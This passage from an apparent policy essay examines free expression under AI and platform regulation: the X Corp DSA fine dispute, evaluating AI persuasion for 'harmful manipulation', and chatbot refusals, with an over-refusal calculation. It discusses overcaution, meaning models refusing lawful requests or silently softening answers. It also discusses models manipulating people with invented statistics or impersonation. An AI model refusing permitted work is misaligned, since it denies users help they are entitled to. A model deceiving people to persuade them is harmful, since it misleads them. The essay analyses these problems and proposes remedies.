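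The other objection concerns jurisdiction. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) supports the challenge to X's €120 million fine. The challenge is the first case against a DSA enforcement decision to reach the EU's General Court. The department objects to how the Commission decided who was the "provider" of X. The fine refers to the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk", or alternatively of X Holdings. The department argues that this disregards the legal separation between a company and its shareholders, brings in unrelated American companies and exposes Musk personally. The announcement presents the case as one of "regulatory overreach" and does not accuse the Commission of censorship.

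According to Cook and Chan, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that it enforces them objectively and transparently.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. A state can have the right to legislate and still calculate a fine from the wrong company's turnover. The court could annul the decision on that ground without ruling on speech, or uphold it without approving the DSA's treatment of lawful content.

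Basing fines on turnover still matters for free expression, because a company that fears a fine based on its owner's whole business has more reason to remove doubtful posts. The same is true of the AI Act, which also ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover. The censorship objection would be much stronger against a future decision that punished X for recommending lawful political posts than it is against a decision about checkmarks and transparency. The unfinished investigation of X's recommender systems could raise that issue.

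### Persuasion and "harmful manipulation"

Of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, "harmful manipulation" is the most likely to bring speech back into safety law. Suppose an evaluator finds that 80 of 1,000 people change their minds about a proposed tax after discussing it with last year's model, and 140 of 1,000 do after discussing it with this year's. The new model is more persuasive, but the numbers don't show whether it manipulated people or just gave better arguments.

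The evaluator has to look at how the model persuaded people. An evaluator doesn't need a view on the tax to detect that the model invented statistics, pretended to be a neighbour or exploited a fear that someone mentioned earlier. The word "harmful" is harder to apply neutrally. If an evaluator counts a shift toward one side as more harmful than a shift toward the other, the safety test has the fault that Mendez found in AB 2839.

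Remedies can also favour one side. If a developer made its model refuse to write persuasive political text, a governing party with paid speechwriters would hardly be affected, but an independent candidate for a town council would lose a cheap source of help. Blocking customers who order thousands of messages for fake accounts does much less damage to lawful campaigning.

The manipulation category lets safety law regulate persuasion, but only in a limited way. The Code is voluntary, applies to a few developers, and puts duties on them rather than on people who make arguments. Evaluators can reduce the danger to free speech by running every test both for and against the tax, and by judging only the methods of persuasion. Dropping manipulation from the Code would be a simpler way to protect free speech, but it would leave nobody clearly responsible for testing a model's ability to deceive people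 before release, since the DSA applies only to services.

### Refusals before anyone speaks

Even a safety law that never mentions opinions can lead developers to restrict lawful speech. Suppose a historian asks a chatbot to translate a 1930s extremist pamphlet for a lecture, and the chatbot refuses. If she translates it herself and a large social network removes her post, the DSA gives her several rights that she does not have when the chatbot refuses.

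| | Network removes her post | Chatbot refuses her request |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The network must explain its decision and the legal or contractual ground (Article 17) | No matching duty |
| Complaint | She has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge (Article 20) | No matching duty |
| Outside review | She can go to a certified dispute body (Article 21) | No matching duty |
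| Public record | The network must send its reasons to a Commission database (Article 24) | No matching duty |

Small platforms are exempt from the last three duties. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which does not give its users these rights, because they apply to hosts and platforms. If ChatGPT also hosts users' prompts, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, OpenAI might have to give reasons for suspending the historian's account over what she typed, but it still would not have to explain why the model declined to write the translation.

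A refusal is less serious than a removal in some ways, because the historian can still publish her own words and try another chatbot. A company may also choose not to offer certain material, just as a newspaper may decline an article. But a refusal is worse in other ways, because every chatbot built on the same model may refuse the same request. And if the model produces a softened translation without any notice, she may never learn that anything is missing.

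Legal pressure tends to run in one direction. A regulator can fine a company for a dangerous answer, but rarely for an unnecessary refusal. The cost can be large because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose five of every million questions about viruses come from someone planning an attack, and a filter stops all five but also refuses one per cent of the harmless questions:

0.01 × 999,995 ≈ 10,000 lawful refusals

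That is about 2,000 students, doctors and researchers refused for each attacker. Refusing them may be reasonable if the attacker could otherwise have started an epidemic, particularly if verified biologists can get fuller access. The same ratio would be clearly unreasonable for a filter against rude jokes. The best free speech argument for a narrow safety law is that it limits these wrongful refusals to subjects where a single missed request could lead to many deaths.

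A narrow law still needs protections for the people it affects. It could require the developer to tell users when a safety rule has led to a refusal or a changed answer, and to give them a way to ask for a review. Automatic notices cost little, but human review would be expensive for millions of conversations, so legislators might reserve it for suspended accounts and professional users. Some explanations would have to stay general, because an attacker could use a precise one to get around the filter.

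Developers could also publish how often their models refuse to answer lawful questions from a standard set, sorted by subject and language, and let outside researchers repeat the test. China's technical document already limits the share of test questions that a model may wrongly refuse. European legislators could adopt this measurement without China's list of forbidden subjects. In the United States, a duty to publish the rate would be compelled speech. However, a count of refusals on a fixed test is closer to the factual reports that courts have allowed than to the definitions of hate speech that they rejected.
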